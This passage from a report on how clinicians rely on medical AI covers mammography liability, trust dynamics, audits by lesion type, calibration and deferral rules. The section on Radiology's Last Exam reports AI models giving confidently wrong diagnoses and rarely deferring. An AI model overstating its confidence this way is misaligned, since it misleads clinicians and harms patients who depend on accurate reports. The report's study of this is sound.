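A radiologist may also keep an AI mark she thinks is wrong, for fear of being sued if it turns out to be right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one scenario, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Nearly three quarters of jurors sided with the patient when an AI had found the bleeding, compared with just over 56% when the scenario did not mention AI and 50% when the AI had missed the bleeding too.

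Telling jurors how often the AI's negative results were wrong made them more lenient toward the radiologist. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleeding, this information reduced the share of jurors who sided with the patient from a half to a third.

The same group later tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects whether jurors side with the patient. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* (2026; final version in *Nature Health*), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues gave 282 people a similar case, in which the AI correctly flagged a brain scan and the radiologist overruled it. When the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's result already visible, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it alone and then again with the AI's result, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The difference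 is about 22 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 33.

Jurors may have given the radiologist credit for extra care, or for forming an independent opinion. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because the radiologist who read alone first also read the scan twice. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that such studies can't predict the outcome of real trials, where jurors hear experts and discuss the case.

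These results suggest that a radiologist takes a greater legal risk by overruling an AI mark than by accepting it. Overruling a mark is risky if the patient turns out to have the disease, while accepting a false alarm usually leads only to an unnecessary test. A radiologist who wants to protect herself would therefore keep doubtful marks, including those on amorphous calcifications, many of which are false alarms. Radiologists who missed a lesion that the AI also missed were blamed about as much as those who missed one without AI, so she would have little legal reason to search less carefully when the software marks nothing. Neither study measured how radiologists respond to these legal risks.

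### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree partly because they define appropriate reliance differently. Cabitza and colleagues put it at 28%, and Nicolson and colleagues put it at 66% with the model's predictions alone, but the two figures aren't comparable. Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if participants used the model when it was more accurate than they were and ignored it when it was less accurate. Cabitza and colleagues also included cases in which the clinician and the AI were both right from the start, but counted these as appropriate only if the clinician became more confident, so a clinician who was already certain and correctly stayed certain would lower the score.

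Researchers who simulate an AI also decide which cases it gets wrong. If the AI calls an obviously benign-looking lesion malignant, most specialists will catch the error, but far fewer will catch it if the benign lesion looks malignant. The Strasbourg study avoided this problem by using a real product's errors, which is one reason to give it more weight on mammography than experiments with invented advice.

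The gap in skill between clinicians and the AI probably matters most in whether they follow it. The primary care physicians were right 11.5% of the time and often followed an AI that was right in about 79% of cases. The dermatologists were already right 64% of the time and mostly ignored an AI of similar accuracy. Taking more advice on an unfamiliar task makes sense, but someone who needs the advice is also less able to notice when it is wrong.

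What researchers can observe depends on when clinicians see the AI's answer. Doctors who have already recorded a diagnosis tend to keep it. If they see the AI's answer while still looking at the image, it can shape what they notice without any visible change of mind. The strongest signs of under-reliance come from studies in which clinicians answered first. In the mammography studies with the clearest signs of over-reliance, the radiologists apparently had the AI's suggestion as they read. However, direct comparisons by Xu and Huang and their colleagues found that the order had little effect on accuracy, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

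The same clinician can also rely on AI too little overall and too much on one lesion type. The dermatologists in Küper's study would have done better on its 24 photographs if they had relied more on the AI. But suppose they met a type of lesion on which the AI was right only half the time, while they were still right 64% of the time on their own and switched to its answer as often as before. They would gain a correct answer in about 2% of cases and lose one in about 5%, so even their cautious use of the AI would lower their accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

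## How does a clinician's trust change from one case to the next?

A clinician who uses an AI model every day keeps revising her opinion of it. In experiments, people usually lose more trust after an error than they gain after a correct answer, and a failure in one part of a system often lowers their trust in the parts that work. A clinician also sees too few cases of an uncommon lesion type to learn how well the model handles it. A radiologist, for example, may see only three cancers a year that appear as architectural distortion.

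### Errors count for more than successes

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) studied how people adjust their trust after each interaction with an automated system, and found that people react especially strongly to failures. In earlier experiments with a simulated production line, people's trust in an automatic quality checker settled at a level related to its accuracy, but they reacted more strongly to its failures than to its successes.

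A simple model shows what this imbalance does over time. Let *T* be the probability that a user gives to the AI being right. After each correct answer she closes a fraction *a* of the gap between *T* and 1, and after each error she lowers *T* by a fraction *b* of its value. If the AI is right with probability *p*, her trust will in the long run average

*T* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If she reacts equally to successes and errors, *a* = *b* and her trust averages *p*, so it is well calibrated. If she reacts three times as strongly to errors as to successes, her trust in an AI that is right 90% of the time will average only 75%.

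*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites two in which people reacted even more strongly to errors, and their trust fell sharply although the system was performing as well as expected. The formula also leaves out the lasting effect that early experience can have. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) describes experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues in which trust was hard to rebuild after people had used a poor system, and sometimes kept falling while the system improved.

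### Abandoning a better forecaster

The best-known experiments on this reaction are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In three of the five studies, people predicted how well business students had done on their course from data in their applications. In the other two, people ranked US states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

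In most of the studies, the researchers randomly chose whether participants first saw results from the model, a human forecaster, both or neither. Participants then chose whether the model's or the human's later predictions would determine their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one study it was someone else.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it forecast more accurately than the human forecasters in every study. The human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for students and 90–97% larger for airline passengers. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of results, 83% had seen the model do better, yet this group was less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform. Seeing the human forecaster's errors had no comparable effect.

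Participants had good reason to lose some confidence in the model. Its predictions for students were off by about 22 percentile points on average, which may have surprised participants who expected a sophisticated model to be nearly perfect. Their mistake was to replace it with a less accurate forecaster. Clinicians have more freedom than these participants, who had to choose one forecaster for a whole set of predictions. Dietvorst's group later found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its predictions slightly.

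### Stated and observed accuracy

A hospital might hope that a published accuracy figure will keep clinicians' trust steady when the AI makes errors. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how long such a figure affects trust. In their experiment, 1,994 online workers predicted whether people at 40 speed-dating meetings would want to see their date again. After each prediction, the workers saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some had read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate, and others had read no figure. After 20 predictions, everyone saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

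Before people saw the scores, the model's stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often they switched to its answer, but only 1.4% afterwards. In a second experiment, with 757 people, the stated accuracy (60% or 90%) had no clear effect once people had seen the model get only 55% right. In a third, with 1,042 people, the stated and observed accuracy varied more widely, and both still had an effect. People also seemed to compare the model's score with their own, and usually trusted the model more if it had done better than they had.

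Clinicians have good reason to give more weight to local results than to a manufacturer's figure, because the local patients may be different. But 20 cases are a small sample. If a model is right 80% of the time, about 9% of users will see it get 13 or fewer of their first 20 cases right. They could conclude that its accuracy is 65% or less, while a colleague who happened to see fewer errors thinks the same software is excellent. The participants also saw an exact score, whereas clinicians usually have to rely on memory.

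### Clinicians notice only some errors

Choudhury and colleagues measured how much 59 nurses and nine physicians trusted an AI's recommendations over 21 written cases. In each case, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation, rated their trust in it from 1 to 7, and then learned whether it was correct. The first four recommendations were correct and the next two were wrong. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust fell from 5.38 on the fourth case to 3.56 on the fifth.

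Participants rated the fifth recommendation before they knew it was wrong, so their rating was not a reaction to the error. They must have found the recommendation less convincing or the case harder. Over the whole series, trust declined in one set of cases but not in the other, even though the AI was right on only 10 of 21 cases in each.

The difference in trust between right and wrong recommendations did not clearly grow over the 21 cases, despite the feedback. Ventura and colleagues likewise found no improvement over 15 skin lesions, but their participants received no feedback. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, which may have had no pattern that they could learn.

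Errors on easy cases probably damage trust most, because clinicians can recognise them. The evidence from this study is indirect. Wrong advice reduced trust by about a third of a point more on cases that participants considered easier, but the result was exploratory, and the ratings came before the feedback.

Trust can also fall when nobody confirms that the AI was wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed 94 radiographers and students X-rays of arms and hands, with results from an AI that was right on 12 of 21 examinations. Each person judged three examinations and never learned the true diagnoses, yet trust fell by the end. Participants presumably reacted to diagnoses they disagreed with, or to heat maps that highlighted the wrong part of the image.

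A radiologist's trust may depend more on which errors she can see than on which matter most. In Strasbourg, second readers were much better at rejecting false alarms on large, harmless calcifications than on benign masses. A false alarm she accepts doesn't reduce her trust until a further test shows it was wrong. If she and the AI both miss a cancer, her trust may even rise, because their agreement appears correct.

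### Does distrust spread from one lesion type to another?

Suppose a radiologist sees an AI raise many false alarms on calcifications. She should trust its marks on calcifications less, but she may also start to doubt its marks on masses. Researchers call the first response component-specific trust and the second system-wide trust.

Early experiments by Lee and Moray found that people's trust was specific to each component. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automated parts, and when one failed, their trust in the others did not change. Keller and Rice found the opposite in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). Their participants flew a simulated drone while two automated aids each monitored a gauge. When one aid was unreliable, people also lost trust in the reliable one.

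*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes later experiments in which distrust still spread when only one of four, or one of eight, gauges had a faulty aid. False alarms spread distrust more than misses did, which is a concern for mammography, where false alarms greatly outnumber missed cancers.

Rice and colleagues also ran two surveys. In one, 94 people imagined a flight, and some of them read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those people had less trust in the masks, and also in the autopilot, the landing gear and other equipment. In the other survey, a faulty fuel light lowered people's trust in the rest of a rental car. This wider loss of trust can be rational, because a fault in one part may be a sign of poor maintenance elsewhere. An AI's errors on calcifications could likewise be a warning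 about masses if a badly adjusted scanner caused the errors. They are a much weaker warning if the AI made them because it saw too few calcifications in training.

In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) tried to stop one component's failures from affecting trust in the others. They asked 82 students to control the lights in four rooms of a simulated house. At first the automation always worked, but then its reliability in one room fell to 60%. One condition used a single voice assistant for the whole house, and the other used a different voice for each room. Trust changed for every room when there was one voice, but fell only for the unreliable room when there were four.

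The students' behaviour was more selective than their stated trust. With either design, they reduced their use of the automation only in the unreliable room. So a radiologist who says calcification errors have made her doubt the whole product may still rely on it for masses, and researchers would need to measure both stated trust and reliance.

Separate outputs for masses and calcifications might help radiologists judge how far to trust the AI on each, but different labels may not be enough. Lopez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people lost trust in all four drones when one was unreliable, even though the drones differed in colour, size and wing shape. Keeping trust separate could be even harder with lesion types, because the radiologist has to classify each lesion herself.

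Experts may be less likely to let one unreliable system lower their trust in others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports that one unreliable drone did not significantly reduce experienced pilots' trust in the rest. In *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, a survey of Swedish breast radiologists, one respondent similarly distinguished between cases, trusting AI fairly well on easy ones but not when the breast tissue was harder to assess.

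Neither result shows how a clinician's trust changes after an AI fails on one lesion type. To test this directly, researchers could make an AI's marks on calcifications less accurate halfway through a set of mammograms, keep its accuracy on masses the same, and measure whether radiologists began to reject more of the correct marks on masses. Researchers do not appear to have done this with clinicians.

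### Why practice alone teaches little

A radiologist who adjusts her trust in the AI separately for each lesion type still needs enough cases of each type to learn from. Suppose she reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, and a tenth of the cancers appear as distortions. Suppose also that the AI misses 14% of cancers, as in the study by Woo and colleagues, and flags 10% of healthy women, about the rate in Larsen and colleagues' data.

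| In one year | Expected number |
|---|---|
| Cancers | 30 |
| Cancers the AI misses | About 4 |
| Cancers that appear as distortions | 3 |
| Healthy women the AI flags | About 500 |
| Healthy women the AI does not flag | About 4,470 |

Three distortions are too few to show whether the AI is good at finding distortions in general. If it misses 40% of them, it still has a 22% chance of finding all three. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 40% miss rate from a 14% one, she would need about 18 distortions, which would take her six years to see. The hospital would probably have updated the software by then.

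Even the total number of misses varies a lot by chance. One radiologist could easily see two misses in a year while a colleague with the same software sees seven. In *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, a radiologist wanted to test AI herself on "thousands and thousands of mammograms" before trusting it. That would show her how often it raises false alarms, but not how well it finds each type of cancer.

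She also sees about 500 false alarms a year, so she may learn to doubt the AI's marks. But when the AI marks nothing on an examination, it is right more than 99.9% of the time, because cancer is rare. She therefore learns from practice to relax when she sees no mark, even though the AI misses one cancer in seven.

Clinicians also learn many outcomes late. In Larsen and colleagues' data, 159 cancers had a score below 10 from the newer version of Transpara. Radiologists had found only 48 of these at screening. The other 111, or 70%, were interval cancers, diagnosed up to two years later. If a radiologist dismisses a mark and the woman has no further tests, the radiologist may not find out for years whether the decision was right. If another hospital diagnoses the cancer, the radiologist may never hear about it.

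### Eleven weeks in Nairobi's clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) shows how clinicians' behaviour can change when they receive feedback during real work. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. The clinics randomly gave about half of their 106 clinicians access to AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to check the patient's record during the visit. It showed green for no concern, yellow for moderate concern and red for serious concern. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red warning but could then ignore it. For comparison, the tool ran in the background for the other clinicians without showing its warnings.

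At first, visits ended with a red warning unresolved at a rate of 35–40%, whether or not clinicians had access to the tool. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached its clinicians and showed them how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with access and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

Clinicians with access to the tool also began to trigger fewer warnings. The share of their visits in which the tool's first check of some part of the record produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% over 11 weeks, while it stayed at 45–50% in the group without access. After the first month, independent physicians found diagnostic errors in 16% fewer visits, and treatment errors in 13% fewer, when clinicians had access. Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool was training clinicians to avoid common mistakes.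 Some of the fall in warnings may have come from clinicians writing fuller notes, since missing vital signs could trigger a warning.

The improvement was uneven. Near the end, the tenth of clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved were getting worse again, and Korom and colleagues suggest that they may have disengaged. Some may instead have disagreed with the tool. The physicians found a diagnostic error in only 46% of visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis, compared with 21% of those that ended with green. An unresolved warning therefore pointed to a possible error but didn't prove that the clinician should have followed the AI.

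The clinicians learned about their own mistakes, which is different from learning where the AI fails. A clinician who obeyed every warning would have scored perfectly on Penda's measure, even if some warnings were wrong. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, also funded the study and took part in the analysis. Still, the study shows that clinicians' behaviour can change within weeks if a tool comments on every visit and managers follow up. Primary care clinicians have many chances to learn from common mistakes, whereas a radiologist sees few malignant distortions.

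### When an update moves the error boundary

A software update can make hard-won experience misleading if, as Bansal and colleagues warned, the new version fails on cases that the old one got right. A hospital can check for this by calculating

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right.

Larsen and colleagues compared two versions of Transpara on cancers found at screening. The older version gave its top score to 642 cancers, and the newer one gave its top score to 631 of those 642, a compatibility of 98.3%. The newer version also gave its top score to 58 cancers that the older one had not, so few radiologists would object to the 11 that lost it. But radiologists would need to know if most of the 11 were of one lesion type, and they could not learn that from the overall figure.

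Clinicians would be unlikely to notice a drop in the AI's sensitivity themselves. If its sensitivity for distortions fell by 10 percentage points, as in the earlier invented example, a radiologist who sees three malignant distortions a year would encounter one extra miss about every three years.

An update can also fix a weakness, as the newer version of Transpara did for some asymmetries. Since clinicians' trust can be slow to recover, a hospital should tell them which lesion types the AI now handles better and show them examples.

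### A local audit by lesion type

A hospital or screening programme can learn much faster than one radiologist by pooling cases. Twenty radiologists who each read 5,000 different examinations a year would together see about 600 cancers, including 60 that appear as distortions. If the AI missed 24 of those 60, the 95% interval for its miss rate on distortions would run from 29% to 53%. That range is wide, but it would be enough to show that the AI misses distortions much more often than its overall miss rate of 14% suggests.

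The audit could work like the one Amoei and colleagues propose, except that radiologists would also record each lesion's type. Staff would use a cancer registry to find interval cancers diagnosed at other hospitals. An expert would need to classify the lesions the radiologist had missed. The programme could then count, for each lesion type, how many cancers and benign lesions the AI had marked and how many of each it had not.

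A small random sample would not be enough for a mammography audit. Before the main Kenyan study, Penda checked 100 randomly chosen responses from an earlier version of its tool and found none that were harmful. By the rule of thumb described earlier, up to about 3% of all the tool's responses could still have been harmful. A mammography audit should include every known cancer and randomly sample only the much larger group of healthy women.

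The programme should decide in advance what result would lead it to revise its advice to radiologists. Suppose it expects the AI to miss 14% of distortions and reviews its advice if the AI misses 14 or more out of 60 in a year. Chance alone would trigger a review in about 3.5% of years. The audit would almost certainly detect a true miss rate of 40%, but it would detect a rate of 25% only about two-thirds of the time. With similar limits for six lesion types, at least one false trigger would occur in almost one year in five, so the programme should first respond to a trigger by checking more cases.

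Such an audit is slow because the programme has to wait about two years for complete results on interval cancers. Before installing an update, it could run the new version on stored examinations with known outcomes, as Larsen and colleagues did. Sorting the results by lesion type would show which parts of the old advice still hold. The programme would still need to monitor new cases, because its scanners and patients may have changed since it stored the images.

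Radiologists could also receive their own results, as Penda's clinicians did. For each lesion type, the results should show how often a radiologist followed the AI when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong, so that she isn't rewarded simply for agreeing with it. One radiologist's results would be reliable only for common events, such as false alarms on calcifications. Missed distortions are rarer, so she would learn more about them from the pooled results than from her own.

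## Should software or a fixed rule decide when to rely on the AI?

In breast screening, the best-tested option is a fixed rule that uses an AI score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists working under such a rule found more cancers and did 44% less reading. Hospitals could instead leave each decision to the clinician, or have the software refer low-confidence cases to a clinician. All three options can fail on particular lesion types, and the most closely studied rules don't take lesion type into account.

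### Leaving the decision to the clinician

A clinician often has information that the software lacks. A radiologist may know that a woman has found a lump, or that an old scar explains a distortion. The radiologist can also see the type of lesion, which an examination score doesn't show. The prostate study by Chen and colleagues suggested that good judgement about individual cases could achieve more than always following the AI.

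Clinicians don't always know when they are likely to be wrong. In *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* ("80% confidence, only 37% success"), Guetta (2026) reports on a study from the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in which professionals diagnosed difficult X-rays correctly only about 37% of the time but remained very confident. Choosing difficult cases exaggerates the problem, because someone who is rightly 80% sure on average will look overconfident on unusually hard images. But these are also the cases in which clinicians most need to notice that they should seek help.

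### What a confidence score means

Software can report a confidence score, the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. The score takes the clinician no extra time and can differ for every lesion. It is often informative. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which ten readers judged 100 chest images with help from language models. High model confidence was associated with correct decisions, though some of that association may reflect easier cases.

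A score is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of disease. When a calibrated model gives lesions an 80% chance of cancer, 80% of them are cancer. This differs from trust calibration, which concerns a person's trust. A score can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for every lesion type. Suppose a model gives 1,000 lesions a score of 80%.

| Lesion type | Lesions scored 80% | Cancers | Actual rate |
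|---|---|---|---|
| Masses | 500 | 475 | 95% |
| Calcifications | 500 | 325 | 65% |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The score is 15 points too low for masses and 15 points too high for calcifications, but a hospital that checked only the total would miss both errors. A different case mix would also break the overall match, as it does for trust.

Developers often correct overconfident models by applying one formula to every score. That can't fix this problem, because a mass and a calcification cluster with the same original score would also get the same corrected score. The hospital would have to correct the scores for each lesion type separately, replacing the 80% with 95% for masses and 65% for calcifications. To estimate the 65% to within 5 points, it would need about 350 calcification clusters with scores near 80%.

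Errors matter more at low risk scores than at high ones. A radiologist would biopsy a lesion with either a 65% or a 95% risk of cancer, so confusing the two doesn't change her decision. But suppose a score of 1.5% means a 0.5% risk for masses and a 2.5% risk for calcifications. Under BI-RADS's 2% threshold for biopsy, the score would suggest follow-up for both, although the calcifications need a biopsy.

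### Images unlike the training data

A model can make high-confidence predictions about a type of lesion missing from its training data, as Young and colleagues' melanoma model did with keratoses. Some developers therefore add a separate check for images unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution detection.

In one common method, the neural network converts each image into a list of numbers that describe its features. The developers average these lists over the training images in each class. The software then measures how far a new image's list is from the nearest class average. If the distance is greater than it is for 95% of ordinary images, the software passes the case to a clinician.

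Most of these warnings may be unnecessary. Suppose 20 of 1,000 skin lesions belong to types missing from the training data. If the check flags 16 of them and 49 (5%) of the other 980, only about a quarter of the 65 flagged lesions are unfamiliar. The check also misses four unfamiliar lesions.

Such a check is most useful when an image looks obviously different from the training images, for instance because the camera was out of focus or the hospital bought a new scanner. It is less useful for a melanoma without pigment, which may look much like the harmless pink bumps in the training images. It also can't help with amorphous calcifications, which are hard to judge but common in mammograms.

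### Confident errors on a radiology exam

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) 2.0, a test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, measures whether AI models avoid confident answers when they are likely to be wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the lab gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. The models rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A correct answer given with high confidence earned full points, a wrong answer given with high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

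The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. A model that answered every case with full confidence would need 69% accuracy to score 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with accuracy close to the radiologists'. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at passing doubtful cases to a human.

Open-weight models (which anyone can download) and models trained for medical use did much worse. They answered almost every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. Using one of these models' confidence scores to decide which cases it should handle would give a hospital little protection against its errors.

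Accuracy on such cases has risen quickly. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% on the first version of the exam, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. The best model had scored about 30% a few months earlier. Companies have released newer models since the second version's results.

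The exam's scoring is more lenient than a hospital should be. A fully confident answer gains as many points when right as it loses when wrong, so it raises the expected score whenever the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. A missed cancer does far more harm than a referral to a radiologist, so a model tuned to do well on this exam would still answer too often in a clinic. With 200 cases from across radiology, the exam is also too small to show which lesion types lead to the confident errors. The lab has announced a full paper that will classify the errors.

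### Deferral

A low confidence score doesn't settle who should decide, since the clinician may be even less reliable on the same case. A deferral rule compares the two. It passes a case to the clinician when her expected loss, meaning the average harm from her errors, is lower than the model's:

expected loss = chance of a missed cancer × harm of a miss + chance of a false alarm × harm of a false alarm.

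The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 masses and 1,000 distortions, with 100 cancers in each group. A missed cancer counts as 49 times as harmful as a false alarm, the ratio that BI-RADS's 2% threshold implies.

| | Masses | Distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the model misses | 8 | 40 |
| Model's false alarms | 90 | 45 |
| Model's loss | 482 | 2,005 |
| Cancers the clinician misses | 15 | 25 |
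| Clinician's false alarms | 72 | 135 |
| Clinician's loss | 807 | 1,360 |

The model should decide about the masses. The clinician should decide about the distortions because the model misses more cancers among them, even though it is right about 91.5% of the distortions and the clinician about only 84%.

Suppose a clinic sees nine masses for every distortion. If it uses the same decision-maker for every lesion, the model is the better choice, with a loss of 634 per 1,000 lesions. If the model handles the masses and the clinician handles the distortions, the loss falls to 570. To find a rule like this, the clinic would need to know how often the model is wrong about each type of lesion, and how often its own clinicians are.

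#### CoDoC

Google DeepMind proposed a deferral system called CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) in *Nature Medicine* (Dvijotham et al., 2023). It uses a hospital's past cases, each with the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis, to work out whether the AI or the clinician was more reliable in each range of scores. It then accepts the AI's answer in the ranges where the AI did better and passes other cases to the clinician.

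On stored mammograms from a UK screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading by radiologists, with no increase in missed cancers. It doesn't need access to the image or the AI's inner workings, so a hospital could add it to an AI product it already uses.

CoDoC's simplicity is also a limitation, because it treats a mass and a distortion with the same score the same way, even if the model is reliable on only one of them. If the model gives malignant distortions middling scores, CoDoC may send them to a clinician. If the model gives them very low scores, CoDoC will probably leave them with the AI because they will look like clear negatives. Google DeepMind described the setting as hypothetical, and later trials in breast screening have tested simpler rules.

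#### AI that reads alone only when it is certain

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch test of another form of deferral on 41,469 stored screening examinations from Utrecht. The AI decided alone when it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The AI was certain in 38% of examinations. The strategy led to 23.6 recalls and 6.6 detected cancers per 1,000 examinations, almost the same as with double reading.

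The group measured uncertainty with entropy, calculated from the model's average probability of cancer, *p*, for the most suspicious region. For two outcomes, the usual formula is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 1 when *p* is 50% and falls to 0 as *p* approaches 0% or 100%, so the rule passes cases with intermediate probabilities to radiologists. The AI separated out the more difficult examinations, as its AUC was 0.87 on those classed as uncertain and 0.96 on the rest.

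But if the model wrongly gives a cancer a low probability, the entropy is low too, so the rule treats the case as certain. The rule would have missed one screen-detected cancer this way, a ductal carcinoma in situ that appeared as calcifications. The case was difficult for people too, since one of the two radiologists had called the breast normal. One miss isn't enough to show that the rule is weak on calcifications.

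### Five ways of using AI on the same mammograms

A hospital can also let the clinician's uncertainty decide when to use the AI. Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, tested this idea in Iran. Four radiologists with two to five years' experience of mammography each read 300 examinations, 60 of them with cancer. They recorded their own answer, saw the AI's marks and risk score, and could then revise it. They could also label a breast as uncertain. The researchers used these answers to calculate the results of five arrangements:

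- **Unaided:** the radiologist's first answer.
- **AI-assisted:** the radiologist's revised answer.
- **AI in uncertain cases:** the revised answer if the radiologist was certain, and the AI's answer otherwise.
- **Union:** the more serious of the two answers, except that a breast stayed "normal" if the radiologist had called it normal and the AI had marked a lesion.
- **AI alone:** the AI's answer.

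| Arrangement | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 83.0% | 67.3% | 87.3% |
| AI-assisted | 84.0% | 70.5% | 86.5% |
| AI in uncertain cases | 84.3% | 70.5% | 91.1% |
| Union | 88.4% | 83.9% | 81.5% |
| AI alone | 88.1% | 80.6% | 75.4% |

Some of these figures differ from those in the paper's abstract, which lists 91.1% as the union's specificity. The results table lists it as the specificity of the uncertain-cases arrangement, and the published recall rates are consistent with the table. The paper also reports two AUCs for AI alone, 85.9% and 88.1%. The higher one is probably right because it is consistent with the separate figures for the four readers. If so, the union ranked cases hardly any better than AI alone.

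The union's specificity reached 81.5% because the radiologists could in effect overrule the AI by calling a breast normal. If the union had simply combined both readers' alarms, every false alarm from the AI would have stood, and specificity could not have exceeded the AI's 75.4%.

Letting the AI settle the uncertain cases left sensitivity at 70.5% and raised specificity by almost 5 percentage points compared with the AI-assisted answers, so it mainly helped by clearing healthy women the radiologist was unsure about. Ahmadinejad and colleagues call this the most consistently beneficial strategy, and suggest the union for places where recalls are a small burden and missed cancers are especially harmful.

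The choice depends on how common cancer is. If these rates held in a population where 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, then for every 1,000 women screened, the union would find about 0.8 more cancers than the uncertain-cases rule and cause about 95 more unnecessary recalls. The union would be better only if a missed cancer were more than about 120 times as harmful as an unnecessary recall.

Nobody worked under the union rule or the uncertain-cases rule. A radiologist who knew that the AI would settle her uncertain cases might label more or fewer cases uncertain. The share of uncertain answers already ranged from 8.5% to 22.6% across readers. The sample also left out examinations that experts had rated "probably benign", the category for lesions that need a follow-up check. The AI had learned partly from experts' assessments, so it may have done well on lesions that puzzled junior radiologists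 but not experts. It might do worse on lesions that experts find ambiguous.

#### Findings added by lesion type

After seeing the AI's results, the radiologists added 24 calcifications, 19 asymmetries, 14 distortions and 11 masses per 1,000 breasts. Ahmadinejad and colleagues interpret this as evidence that AI reduces missed lesions, especially calcifications. But these counts don't show how many of the added findings were cancer.

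The usual advice to doubt AI marks on calcifications may be wrong for this software, though with many products a radiologist would have good reason to suspect that the added calcifications were mostly false alarms. This software's calcification detector raised only 0.1 false marks per image, compared with 0.89 for its detector for larger lesions. It also processes the mammogram at a much higher resolution than most research models do.

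### Separate roles

The radiologists in the Iranian study gained only about 1 point in AUC from seeing the AI's results, although the AI alone scored 5 points higher than they did. Findings like this support giving people and software separate jobs, so that clinicians don't have to decide how far to trust each AI result. Agarwal and colleagues argued for separate roles in 2023, as did Rajpurkar and Topol in 2025. A hospital can also test such a workflow as a whole before adopting it, which is harder when performance depends on how each clinician responds to the AI.

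One option is to use AI as an extra reader. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes this approach in GEMINI, a UK study. Two people read every mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's recommendation. If they decided against recall but the AI recommended it, two or three senior readers looked again with the AI's marks. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, examinations above a set AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than double reading alone.

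If an AI only adds cases for review, radiologists don't see its result when they first read a mammogram, so the lack of a mark can't make them less careful. If the AI is poor at finding distortions, women with distortions still get the usual two readers. The main drawbacks are extra work and false alarms, and with many products most of the false alarms will be on calcifications.

The senior readers may also dismiss a correct warning, as the second readers in Strasbourg sometimes did. The AI can make this more likely by marking the wrong place, because a panel that checks only the marked area could clear a woman whose score was rightly high. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, the AI marked the site of the cancer in 16 of 46 examinations and somewhere else in another 11.

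### Triage in the MASAI trial

Triage by AI can save radiologists work, whereas using AI as an extra reader doesn't. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations that the AI system, Transpara, had scored from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks.

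If about 10% of examinations get the top score, screening 100 women takes 110 readings instead of 200, a saving of 45%. The actual saving was 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

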